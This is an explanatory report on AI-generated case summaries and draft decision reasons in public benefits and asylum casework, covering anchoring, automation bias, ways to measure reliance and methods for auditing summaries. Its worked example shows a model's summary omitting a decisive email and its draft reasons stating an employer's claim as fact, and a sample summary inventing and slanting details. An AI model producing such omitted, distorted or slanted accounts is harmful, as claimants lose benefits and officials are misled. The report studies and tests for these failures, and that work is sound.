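# AI-generated case summaries and draft justifications in public administration: anchoring, unverified reasoning and safeguards

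## What the tools do with a case file and how they can sway an official

Public authorities decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as who receives unemployment benefit, who may stay in a country as a refugee, and who gets a licence or a grant. An official, meaning the public employee who decides the case or prepares the decision, reads the file, applies the rules and writes down the reasons. Some agencies now use language models, AI systems that produce text, for part of the reading and writing. The UK Home Office, for instance, has tried them on asylum cases. The official still decides, but may start from the model's summary of the case and sign reasons that nobody has checked against the documents.

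### One file, from documents to signature

Marta Lind is an invented claimant with an invented 64-page case file. She packed orders on the night shift in a warehouse, resigned on 3 March and claimed unemployment benefit. In this example, the law pays someone who quit only if she had good cause and first tried to keep the job. The procedure follows the one that *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes for the US state of Colorado. The claimant explains why she left, the employer can dispute her explanation, and the official questions one or both of them where their accounts differ.

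- Pages 1–6: the claim form. "I could not carry on with nights."
- Pages 7–9: the employer's reply. She resigned of her own accord, and day shifts were available.
- Pages 10–38: contract, rotas and payslips, the last of which runs to 10 March.
- Pages 39–46: emails. On page 41, dated 12 February, she asks her supervisor for day shifts on her doctor's advice, and the supervisor answers that there are none.
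- Page 47: a doctor's letter of 9 February, advising her to stop night work.
- Pages 48–64: the transcript of a telephone interview.

AI output enters this file at three points. Before the official opens the file, the model writes a case summary, a short text that condenses the documents or interviews in one person's file: "Claimant resigned on 3 March, citing difficulty with night shifts. Employer states that day shifts were available." Each sentence has a source link, a reference to the passage that supports it. Both links work and both sentences are accurate, but the summary leaves out the email on page 41.

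A flag is a mark or score that a system uses to single out a file or passage for attention. Ms Lind gave 3 March as her last day, but her payslip runs a week longer because of holiday pay, and the system flags the mismatch. It has no test for a conflict between an employer's reply and the same employer's emails, so it does not flag page 41. A flag is only a reason to look. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) reports a police modeller's account of his road-collision model, which looked almost 100% accurate because crashes are rare, although only one in five of the crashes it predicted took place (a precision of 20%).

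The official reads the summary, clears up the payslip and opens the decision screen, which shows the draft reasons. These are AI-generated text that states why a decision is to be taken, and the official can sign or edit them. They read, "The claimant left her employment without good cause. Day shifts were available to her and she did not ask for them." Between the summary and the draft, the employer's claim has become a statement of fact, and page 41 contradicts the statement that she did not ask for day shifts. This is unverified reasoning, which means stated reasons whose facts, rules or inferences nobody has checked against the file and the law. The official changes a word and signs, and the refusal is sent.

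The agency can truthfully say that it had a human in the loop, since a person had to act before the AI output took effect, but this doesn't show how well that person checked. Some months later, a quality team may pull Ms Lind's case in a dip sample, a small selection of finished cases or summaries checked for quality. If the team also begins with the summary, it may well miss page 41 too.

### Why agencies want them

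Officials get many cases wrong without any AI. Magesh and colleagues cite estimated error rates of 20–40% in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system, from a Government Accountability Office report that they date to 2008. They also write that 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect. Their source for that figure is a federal table of "Case and Procedural Error Rates", so it may include denials in which the office broke a procedural rule but the family was ineligible anyway. Payments can also be late. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment payments made on time fell from 90% to 52%. The Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank that is critical of the technology, reports that in states like Hawaii one public job in four was vacant. An overworked official with a quarter of an hour to read 64 pages can miss page 41 without any AI, and it is fair to compare a tool with that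 official, not with an ideal reader.

Magesh and colleagues ran a randomised trial of an AI tool that drafts questions for claimants and employers. The officials liked the tool, but it saved them an average of four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of a first figure, account or conclusion on a later judgement, even when the first one is wrong or irrelevant. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), subjects watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the gap. Tversky and Kahneman proposed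 that people start from the first value and don't adjust far enough away from it.

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether random numbers also sway professionals in their own field, using German lawyers. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes an experiment in which judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read a fictitious file about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation. Although the instructions stated that the number was random, they gave higher sentences after the higher demand. In case they had not believed the instructions, the researchers ran a further experiment in which junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice loaded to give three or nine. Most of them (79%) called the number irrelevant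 to their decision, but it still affected their sentences. Across this line of research, experienced judges were no less susceptible than junior lawyers, though they were more certain of their answers.

The effect can be large. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an earlier study in which judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered 12 months, although the "prosecutor" was a computer science student. Englich also reports that the prosecution's demand shifts the defence lawyer's recommendation towards it, apparently without the lawyer noticing. This matters for quality control, where an independent check is a review by someone who has not seen the AI output or who is not responsible for the decision. A reviewer who is not responsible for the decision but has seen the output can still be swayed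 in the same way.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, which is large, and it stays large after a correction for unpublished null results. But the effect is smaller, or absent, when the anchor is a random number and when people have incentives or some help against bias, which somewhat weakens the evidence from the wheel and the dice. The results also vary so much that the average is a poor forecast for any particular office. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues pooled the studies of numeric decisions in law. According to the summary in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, the effect also appears in criminal cases, though somewhat more weakly than in civil ones, and a counter-figure from the other side only partly offsets it.

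Nearly all of this work is about numbers. Benefit amounts and risk scores are numbers too, but a case summary is mostly prose. It is plausible that a statement such as "claimant resigned, citing difficulty with night shifts" sways a reader as "nine months" does, but this is an inference. The weaker results for random numbers should not reassure anyone either. A summary comes from the file, so a sensible reader should give it some weight. This makes excessive influence harder to spot than in the dice experiments, where any movement towards the number was a mistake.

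### Automation bias

Automation bias means following a system's output despite available evidence against it, which researchers call an error of commission, or missing a problem because the system did not report it, which they call an error of omission. An official makes the first error by signing "she did not ask for them" with page 41 open on the other screen, and the second by never looking at the emails because the system did not flag them.

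Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and people without it did better than those who had it. *Automation*, a NASA report on a comparison of this kind, says that having an aid caused the omission errors but also modestly improved performance on events where the aid did not fail. Whether an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and how serious a failure is, and a flight simulation with students can't establish either for a benefits office.

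There is little direct evidence from government offices. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, reviewed 35 systematic reviews on AI in government and were surprised by how little of that literature addressed automation bias. From broader human-factors research, they conclude that automation bias affects experts as much as novices and seems to get worse as the automation improves. They define it as an attitude of blind trust. Defining it by behaviour is safer, because the same review found officials who used an algorithm despite distrusting it, and others who trusted it but did not use it.

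Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI output, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct AI output. If the summary had pointed to page 41 and the official had dismissed it as machine clutter, Ms Lind would still have lost her benefit. Alberdi et al. (2009) object that "over-reliance" suggests a credulous user, so managers respond with training, which does not address all the causes. The objection is fair, and the word is best kept for the result, that someone accepted wrong output, with the cause left open.

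### Five routes from output to decision

The causes are several, and they call for different remedies.

An official cannot weigh a fact that the summary omits. One who works from "Claimant resigned on 3 March, citing difficulty with night shifts" does not know about the email and cannot discover it by thinking carefully about the summary. Source links do not help, because an omitted fact has no sentence in the summary to link from. Officials also skip pages, but different officials probably skip different ones, whereas a model that tends to drop email chains may drop them in every file of this type.

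A summary can also sway an official through framing, because the first account they read affects how they interpret everything after it. "I could not carry on with nights" sounds like a complaint about working hours to an official who has just read the summary, but one who has just read the doctor's letter will take it as a statement about health. This is anchoring by text, subject to the earlier caveat about numbers.

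An official who does go back to the file may do so to confirm the summary. The summary reads "Employer states that day shifts were available"; the official clicks the link, finds the sentence on page 8 and is satisfied. This check establishes only that the employer made the claim. The sentencing research offers some support for this tendency to look for confirmation. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high demand than after a low one. Englich lists this mechanism, selective accessibility, as one of four that psychologists have proposed, so it is not the settled explanation. Zerilli and colleagues found some evidence that officials follow an algorithm when it confirms what they already thought. If so, the draft refusal will most strongly sway an official who already doubted people who quit.

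Disagreeing with a draft also takes more work than accepting it. An official can sign "without good cause" with a click, but rejecting it means finding page 41, rewriting the paragraph and possibly telling a manager why this grant departs from the draft. In the Colorado trial, the time officials spent editing drafts in complex cases cancelled out the time saved on the first version, so disagreeing takes the most work in the files where a correction is most likely to matter. Zerilli and colleagues report that making people accountable for their decisions seems to make them more discriminating about algorithmic output, but this presumably depends on what they have to account for. If the office demands an explanation only from officials who depart from the draft, they have more reason to sign it.

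Finally, fluent reasons look like checked reasons. The sentence "Day shifts were available to her and she did not ask for them" reads like a finding. When officials wrote every such sentence themselves, a well-built paragraph was weak evidence that its author had reviewed the file. A model can produce the same paragraph without that review. Tversky and Kahneman called part of this problem the illusion of validity. People are more confident when pieces of information fit together well, and overlapping pieces raise confidence while adding little or nothing to accuracy. The summary and the draft reasons in Ms Lind's case agree, but one model wrote both from the same pages, so the official should count them as one opinion.

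### An accurate summary can still anchor

More accurate models will solve some of these problems, but not all of them. If the summary had put the resignation on 3 February, before the doctor's letter, it would be wrong, and an official who checked the date could correct it. A better summary would also include the missing email.

Now suppose the model includes every relevant fact in its summary. One version begins with Ms Lind's resignation, then gives the employer's statement that day shifts were available, and ends with the doctor's letter and the email. Another begins with the doctor's letter, then gives her request, the supervisor's refusal and the resignation, and ends with the employer's statement. Both contain the same facts and source links, and a reviewer who checked either for errors would pass it. If officials who read the first version refuse Ms Lind more often than officials who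 read the second, that difference is anchoring, which an accuracy score won't detect.

The two faults can also occur together, as when an official corrects a wrong date but keeps the conclusion it suggested. Doing without the model does not remove the problem, because a handover note from a human colleague also has to present something first. But the order in which people see information can be changed. Englich suggested, for example, that in court the defence should make its final case before the prosecutor requests a specific sentence.

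## Measuring how far officials follow AI output

An agency can measure how far AI summaries sway officials by comparing what people decide when they see the output with what they decide when they see none, or see different output. The share of AI drafts that officials sign is easier to collect but is a poor guide. The comparison takes more effort because someone has to arrange it before anyone decides a case.

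### Amounts

Suppose Ms Lind's agency also thinks it overpaid her, and an official has to estimate by how much. The official goes through the payslips and arrives at $400. The model then proposes $1,000, and the official settles on $700. Weight of advice expresses this movement as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (700 − 400) / (1,000 − 400) = 0.5

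On the weight of advice measure, an official who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it outright scores 1. The score doesn't show whether the official was right to move. An official who raises an overpayment estimate from $400 to $700 after seeing advice of $1,000 scores 0.5. If the true overpayment was $900, the official's error shrank from $500 to $200, but if it was $450, the error grew from $50 to $250. The measure is also unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who starts at $990, sees $1,000 and ends at $970 because of a payslip they had overlooked scores −2, and a few such cases can badly distort an average.

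A bigger practical problem is that the formula requires an initial answer from the official, given before they see the AI output. Officials who start a case by reading the AI summary never form one, and asking them to do so changes the order of their work, which may itself change their decision.

The anchoring index avoids this by comparing groups. Each group sees a different figure, and nobody has to answer twice:

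anchoring index = (median estimate after the high figure − median estimate after the low figure) / (high figure − low figure)

The index for the wheel-of-fortune experiment is 20/55, or 0.36. It is also about 0.36 for the experiment in which judges considered a demand of 34 or 12 months, using average sentences instead of medians. The match is a coincidence, but the values give a sense of scale. An agency could run the same test by giving two groups of officials the same overpayment file, one with a draft figure of $600 and the other with $1,000. If the groups' medians were $720 and $880, the index would be 0.4.

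Many decisions are a yes or a no, and for those the agency has to count officials. If it recorded their first answers, it can count how many of those who disagreed with the draft switched. If 60 officials would have granted Ms Lind's claim and 15 of them change to a refusal after reading the draft refusal, the switching rate is 25%. Without first answers, the agency can compare groups that read different versions of the summary. Suppose 50% refuse after one version and 38% after another with the same facts in a different order. The order then accounts for the difference of about 12 percentage points, provided that the agency assigned the versions at random and the groups were large enough.

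### Why a high acceptance rate proves nothing

Take a tool that drafts reasons in 100 cases and gets 90 right, and three officials who each review all 100.

| | Correct drafts signed (of 90) | Wrong drafts signed (of 10) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 90 | 10 | 100% |
| Official B | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Official C | 81 | 9 | 90% |

B and C have the same acceptance rate, but B catches every wrong draft while C catches one in ten, about what C would catch by rejecting every tenth draft unread. The acceptance rate rises when the tool improves or when officials stop reading the drafts.

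The share of decisions that match the AI drafts also doesn't show whether the drafts influenced the official or the official already agreed with them. An official who decided all 100 cases before opening any drafts might still match 90 of the drafts, even though the tool had no effect on those decisions.

Counting correct and wrong drafts separately solves the first problem. C accepted 9 of 10 wrong drafts (over-reliance) and rejected 9 of 90 correct ones (under-reliance). But someone has to know which drafts were wrong, and a good tool produces few of them. If 2% are wrong, an agency has to review about 500 drafts to find ten wrong ones. If an official caught nine of those ten, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate would still run from about 56% to nearly 100%.

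The agency also needs to measure how accurate people are without a draft, to tell whether the AI output influenced them or they would have reached the same conclusion anyway. It therefore needs three accuracy figures: without AI output, with correct output and with wrong output.

### An experiment with 125 caseworkers

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured all three in *LLMs in social services*. Their subjects were 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations who help people apply for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme often called food stamps. Most were in touch with the Los Angeles area's benefit services, and they had about four years' experience on average.

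The researchers had a language model turn federal records of benefit agencies' mistakes into multiple-choice questions. Quality-control auditors then revised the questions and confirmed the answers. One question was whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A client over 60 can, but a younger client who is not legally disabled can't. Each caseworker answered 45 questions. A control group of 31 saw only the question and a card with the client's details. The other 94 also saw a suggestion that appeared letter by letter, like a chatbot's reply.

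The researchers used real answers collected in advance from two models rather than a live chatbot. For each question, they chose the most helpful correct answer and, where the models had made a mistake, the most plausible wrong one. This let them set the tool's accuracy, and they used ten levels from 53% to 100%. The results stay useful as models improve, because an agency can look up the result for its own tool's level of accuracy.

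Caseworkers without help answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with the 20–25% expected from random guessing. Those with the weakest tools (53–73% accurate) got 57% right, those with middling tools (80–93%) got 73%, and those with the best (96–100%) got 76%.

Averages like these don't show what happens when the tool is wrong. The models had produced usable wrong answers to only 35 of the study's 89 questions, and these tended to be the harder ones. On those 35, caseworkers got 38% right without help, 73% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions therefore raised the error rate by 19.5 points, from 62% to 81.5%.

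Gosciak and colleagues found that the caseworkers could hardly tell a good tool from a bad one. After the test, the caseworkers estimated how many of the suggestions had been correct, and the correlation between their estimates and the true accuracy was only 0.04, or 0.13 among those who had passed an attention check. They also showed no significant difference in how often they agreed with good and bad tools. Some were more inclined to agree than others, and how often they had accepted earlier suggestions predicted whether they would accept the next one.

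People who thought more highly of their tool scored better because of the study's design, not because they had judged the tool well. Even the worst tool was right 53% of the time, compared with 49% for the control group, so trusting the tool more raised scores on average, whatever its quality. A test that included a tool with 30% accuracy might have found that people who thought more highly of their tool scored worse.

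Four questions resembled casework most closely, because the right answer depended on the client's circumstances, as with the travel costs. Caseworkers answered 33% of these correctly without a suggestion, 68% with a correct suggestion and 7% with a wrong one. Four questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but this kind of mistake matters in a file like Ms Lind's, where the general rule is clear and the outcome depends on one email.

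### How accurate does a tool have to be?

The three figures are enough to work out a break-even accuracy, the point at which people do as well with the tool as without it. Call the tool's accuracy p. People see a correct suggestion in a share p of cases and a wrong one in the rest, so their expected accuracy is

p × (accuracy with a correct suggestion) + (1 − p) × (accuracy with a wrong suggestion)

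Setting this equal to their accuracy without help and solving for p gives

break-even = (without help − with wrong) / (with correct − with wrong)

For the 35 questions, this is (38 − 18.5) / (72.9 − 18.5), or about 36%, so even a tool that is wrong nearly two times in three would do no harm on average. The accuracy needed to avoid harm is much higher on questions that people can already answer.

| Questions | Without help | With correct suggestion | With wrong suggestion | Break-even |
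|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion lowers caseworkers' accuracy much more than a correct one raises it. A tool that is 80% accurate would leave their accuracy on easy questions almost unchanged, at 74% instead of 75%, but would raise it from 22% to 57% on hard ones. Attention didn't help much, since people who passed the attention check would need a tool that is 86% accurate to do as well on easy questions as they would without it, slightly higher than for the whole sample.

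The 81% break-even for easy questions needs some caution, both because it rests on four questions and because the researchers sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard after the test, according to how the control group had done. A question could therefore count as easy partly because the control group got lucky with it, which would inflate the "without help" figure in the formula. The same effect lowers the break-even for hard questions. Three questions that the researchers picked beforehand and put to everyone avoid this problem. Caseworkers got 58% of them right alone, 82% with correct suggestions and 25% with wrong ones, for a break-even of 59%. The study's regression line for the whole 45-question test crosses the control group's score at a tool accuracy of about 48%, slightly below the lowest level tested. Even without sorting by difficulty, the break-even ranges from 36% to 59%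 depending on which questions are included.

An agency should measure how far its officials follow the tool's output in its own cases, and compare that with the tool's accuracy on the same sort of case. A single accuracy score is no use if most of the tool's mistakes are in cases that officials would have got right without it.

The formula also weights all errors equally. An agency might reasonably think it worse to cause an error than to fail to prevent one, especially if someone loses their food budget as a result. If the agency gives each correct answer lost through a wrong suggestion three times the weight of each correct answer gained, the break-even on the 35 questions rises from 36% to 63%.

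The Los Angeles chatbot that inspired the experiment gives an idea of how accurate real tools were. Nava, a public benefit corporation, built it for caseworkers, and 41 of the study's 125 participants had taken part in its pilot. When the researchers tested it, the chatbot answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. It got 76% on open-ended versions of the same questions, often because it focused on a minor point and didn't answer the question. The lower figure is more relevant because officials don't get their cases in multiple-choice form. It is well above the break-even for most of these questions and a little below it for the easy ones. The comparison is rough, because the chatbot may well do better than its average on easy questions and because, unlike the simulated suggestions, it quotes the policy documents it relies on.

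The 36% figure probably would not carry over to officials. These caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide claims. They have to cover a dozen or more programmes, and only 4% called themselves very familiar with the material. An official who handles only unemployment claims would presumably get more right unaided, which would move the break-even towards the figure in the easy row. The task was also different, because caseworkers had been asked not to look anything up and so had no file to check the suggestion against. The suggestion answered a question about the rules rather than condensing 64 pages about one person, so the experiment did not test the effect of a summary that leaves out page 41.

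### Correct suggestions that nobody used

Wrong suggestions did harm, but Gosciak and colleagues consider caseworkers' failure to use correct ones a much larger problem, which they call the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers were less accurate than the tool once its accuracy reached about 80%, and the gap was wide above 90%. On hard questions where every suggestion was correct, they got 65% right, although copying the suggestions would have given them 100%. Caseworkers with the best tools scored three points higher than those with middling tools, but the middling group had 17 people, so the difference could be chance.

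The figures for the 35 questions support them. If a 90% accurate tool made suggestions on 100 such questions, caseworkers would reject about 24 of its 90 correct suggestions. Its ten wrong suggestions would lead them to give about two wrong answers where they would otherwise have been right. By this count, under-reliance is about twelve times as common as over-reliance.

But these figures measure different kinds of loss. The 24 are answers that people could have got right by following the tool, and many of them would also have been wrong without it. The two are new mistakes by people who would have answered correctly on their own, so an applicant affected by one is worse off because of the tool. Someone who cares mainly about the total number of errors will worry about the 24, while someone who thinks an agency has a special duty not to introduce errors will put more weight on the two, and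 the experiment can't settle which view is right.

If people can't tell correct suggestions from wrong ones, encouraging them to trust the tool will make them accept more of both, and warning them about its mistakes will make them accept fewer of both. Either could be worth doing, depending on which side of the break-even point the tool is on, but neither makes people better at spotting errors. The researchers suggest including verbatim quotations from the policy so that people can check the answer. This depends, they add, on staff having the time and motivation to check, and 37% of their own participants had failed the attention check.

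As in the Colorado trial, the help saved hardly any time. The median question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

### Three Dutch experiments that found no automation bias

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) appears to contradict all this. It reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants, none of which found automation bias.

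Participants played school board members who had to dismiss one of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that it was 95% accurate. The researchers never gave the lowest score to the teacher with the worst evaluation, so participants who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher had followed the score against the evaluation.

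Few participants followed the advice. In the first experiment, 11.5% followed the algorithm and 11.9% followed the consultants. In the second, 10.8% followed the algorithm and 9.5% followed the consultants. The civil servants were significantly less willing to follow the algorithm (4.8%) than the consultants (8.6%).

Both sets of results can be right, because the studies measure different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define automation bias as following an algorithm more than a human adviser who gives the same advice, and none of their participants decided without a score. Suppose a wrong suggestion cuts accuracy from 75% to 30%, whether it comes from a chatbot or a colleague. A study that compares the two will find no automation bias, while one that compares the chatbot with no advice will find a loss of 45 percentage points. The Dutch design is the right one for testing whether people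 defer to machines as such, but an agency that wants to know whether its tool will cause wrong decisions needs the comparison with no advice.

A second difference may matter more in practice. The Dutch participants saw the evidence against the score in the same table, in a written evaluation of a sentence or two. About four in five followed the evaluation, and the share was higher among the civil servants. The caseworkers had only their own knowledge to check the chatbot against. This suggests that people can resist a bad output when the evidence against it is short and on the same screen, though the experiments didn't vary where the evidence appeared. The official in Ms Lind's case would have to search for the evidence.

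The finding of no difference is also imprecise. In the first two experiments combined, the odds of following the algorithm were 1.07 times the odds of following the consultants, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.48. These data are consistent with a modest preference for or against the algorithm.

The civil servants were surveyed a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm with nationality as one of its criteria and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. A third of the participants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who said they hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between algorithm and consultants was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and could be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the scandal made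 people wary. That seems plausible, and it means that the civil servants' figures reflect the unusual month in which they were collected.

The second experiment also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For half the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed her in 12.3% of cases, against 8.6% when she had a Dutch surname. The researchers had predicted the direction and report a one-sided p-value of 0.042, but the two-sided value is 0.083, which would not pass the usual threshold. Most of the gap came from the group that believed consultants had produced the score (12.9% against 6.2%). The gap in the algorithm group was one percentage point, although the difference between the two groups could be chance. The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher when she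 had a Moroccan surname. The scandal may explain this too, or they may have guessed what the survey was about. The evidence is weak, but an agency can easily check for the pattern by breaking down its own acceptance figures by group, with correct and wrong output counted separately.

### Does training help?

Some people may defer to advice less than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Because the first answer was recorded, the researchers could see directly who switched, and whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

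The cadets were less prone to distortion than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues think this may be because West Point teaches its students about AI and about decisions under pressure, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point. They were volunteers from a single course who earned a small bonus for taking part, and the public had done the experiment earlier, in a different survey. The result is encouraging for agencies that plan to train their staff, but it doesn't show that a training day would have the same effect as a military education.

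The same paper gives an example of under-reliance. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the researchers, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

It also cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The caseworkers showed no such pattern, but they used their tool for only about half an hour. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that deference could grow as officials get used to systems that usually work. An agency that measures reliance in the first week of a pilot should therefore measure it again later, because the figure may be higher after a year.

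### When there is no single right answer

Two careful officials could disagree about whether Ms Lind had "good cause" to resign, because the question is partly a matter of judgement. AI output on such questions can't be sorted neatly into correct and wrong. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied another task that involves judgement. They asked 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as whether a speaker was expressing hesitancy about vaccines. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw labels proposed by a language model, either as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

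The suggestions didn't make workers faster. In the main set of conversations, workers spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and said they understood the task better. They also accepted suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels significantly. As far as the researchers could tell, they weren't simply clicking through, since they failed the built-in comprehension questions no more often than the others did. The researchers could detect the suggestions' influence only by comparing the labels with those of people who had worked unaided.

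Schroeder and colleagues then scored the language model using the workers' labels as the correct answers. The model scored significantly higher when the workers had seen its suggestions. An agency runs into the same circularity if it treats signed decisions as correct and checks how often the drafts agreed with them. The tool in the earlier example was right in 90 cases out of 100, but it would score 100% against the decisions of official A, who signed everything. To avoid this, the correct answers have to come from people who have not seen the output.

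## Testing case summaries before and after they go into use

To test a case summary, an agency needs someone who hasn't seen it to read the file and write down what a good summary would contain.

### Listing the facts that matter

The list should come from the legal rule. If someone resigned, Ms Lind's agency pays her only if she had good cause and first tried to keep the job. The list for resignations would therefore include when the job ended, why she left, any medical advice, what she asked of the employer and how the employer answered. A list for asylum interviews would include who threatened the applicant, why, and whether the applicant could live safely elsewhere in the country. Each item is a fact that could change the decision.

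A marker then compares the summary with the file and looks for four kinds of error:

- Invention: the summary states something that the file does not contain.
- Omission: the summary leaves out a fact on the list.
- Distortion: the summary reports a fact but changes it, for instance by moving a date or turning a possibility into a certainty.
- Slant: the facts are right, but the wording or order favours one side.

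A marker can find inventions and distortions by checking each sentence of the summary against the file, and source links make this quicker. To find omissions, the marker has to start from the list of facts and look for each one in the summary. An agency that tests only whether the sentences are true will miss omissions, including the email on page 41.

### Scoring one interview

Suppose Ms Lind's telephone interview included these answers:

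1. "I started getting dizzy on nights after Christmas. I nearly fell by the conveyor."
2. "The doctor told me to stop working nights."
3. "I emailed my supervisor and asked for days. He said there weren't any."
4. "I didn't go over his head. I didn't know you could."
5. "My last day was 3 March."

The model summarises them as follows: "The claimant left on 3 March because she found night work tiring. She turned down a transfer to another site. She admitted that she had not approached senior management."

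The marker gives 10 points to an error that could reverse the decision by itself, 3 to one that could change how the official weighs the evidence, and 1 to anything smaller.

| Interview | Summary | Error | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last day was 3 March | "left on 3 March" | None | 0 |
| Dizzy on nights, nearly fell | "found night work tiring" | Distortion | 3 |
| Doctor told her to stop nights | Nothing | Omission | 10 |
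| Asked for day shifts and was told there were none | Nothing | Omission | 10 |
| Did not know she could go over her supervisor's head | "admitted that she had not approached senior management" | Slant | 3 |
| Nothing about a transfer | "turned down a transfer" | Invention | 10 |

The total is 36. Totals are useful for comparing two tools on the same files but a poor way to pass or fail a single summary, because ten trivial errors would count as much as one missing medical opinion. It is safer to fail any summary with a 10-point error, whatever its total. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the agency should set them before it sees any results and check whether its preferred tool still scores better under different weights.

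The official in Ms Lind's case saw a two-sentence summary that reported her resignation and the employer's claim about day shifts. The summary contains no inventions or distortions, but it omits two items on the list, the doctor's advice and the request for day shifts, so it scores at least 20 and fails.

The marker should also record which side each error helps. An agency might accept a tool that makes a few errors in each direction, but not one that makes the same number of errors if nearly all of them leave out facts that help the applicant.

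### Repeat runs and comparisons

A language model can produce a different summary each time it reads the same file. If it drops the doctor's advice in one run out of ten, a single test will probably miss the problem. Ten runs would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of revealing it, and thirty runs a 96% chance. But repeat runs can't replace a varied set of files, because even two hundred runs on ten files would reveal little about how the model summarizes other files.

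The agency also has to compare the accuracy of summaries across groups of applicants, even if the model isn't given their sex or nationality separately. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* describes a UK government tool that sorts the public's replies to consultations by theme. Its developers kept demographic details out of the model's prompts, but the tool was still systematically less accurate for some demographic groups. They had warned that a model may do worse on replies in poor English or with a lot of slang. Summaries of asylum interviews, which are often conducted through an interpreter, seem at least as likely to have this problem.

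The department's main safeguard was to have people review the list of themes. That works for a consultation because a theme missed in one reply will probably turn up in another. It protects much less in casework, where a fact left out of one person's case summary won't turn up in anyone else's.

Comparing real files can show that a tool serves one group worse, but the groups' files may differ in other ways. A swap test avoids this problem by changing only the applicant's sex or nationality and running the same file again. Rickman (2025) ran such a test in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using the care records of 617 people from a London council. Summaries by Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more prominently and in more serious terms than women's, while those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. A council could have avoided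 this slant by choosing Llama 3, but it would have needed the test to know that. The study compared the wording of summaries, not care decisions, so it doesn't show that any woman would have received less help.

Finally, the agency should have officials summarise some of the same files and mix their summaries with the model's, so that the marker doesn't know which is which. A 20% failure rate for the AI summaries is a strong argument against the tool if 5% of the officials' summaries fail, but a weak one if 30% do.

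### The Home Office pilot

The UK Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in 2024. The first, in May and June, had 60 officials using the tool and 15 in a comparison group. The second, in September and October, had 45 and 15. All the officials worked in two units, which the department chose because they were available. They logged details of 334 cases in the test group and 95 in the comparison group.

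On average, the test group reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. This implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The officials logged their own times.

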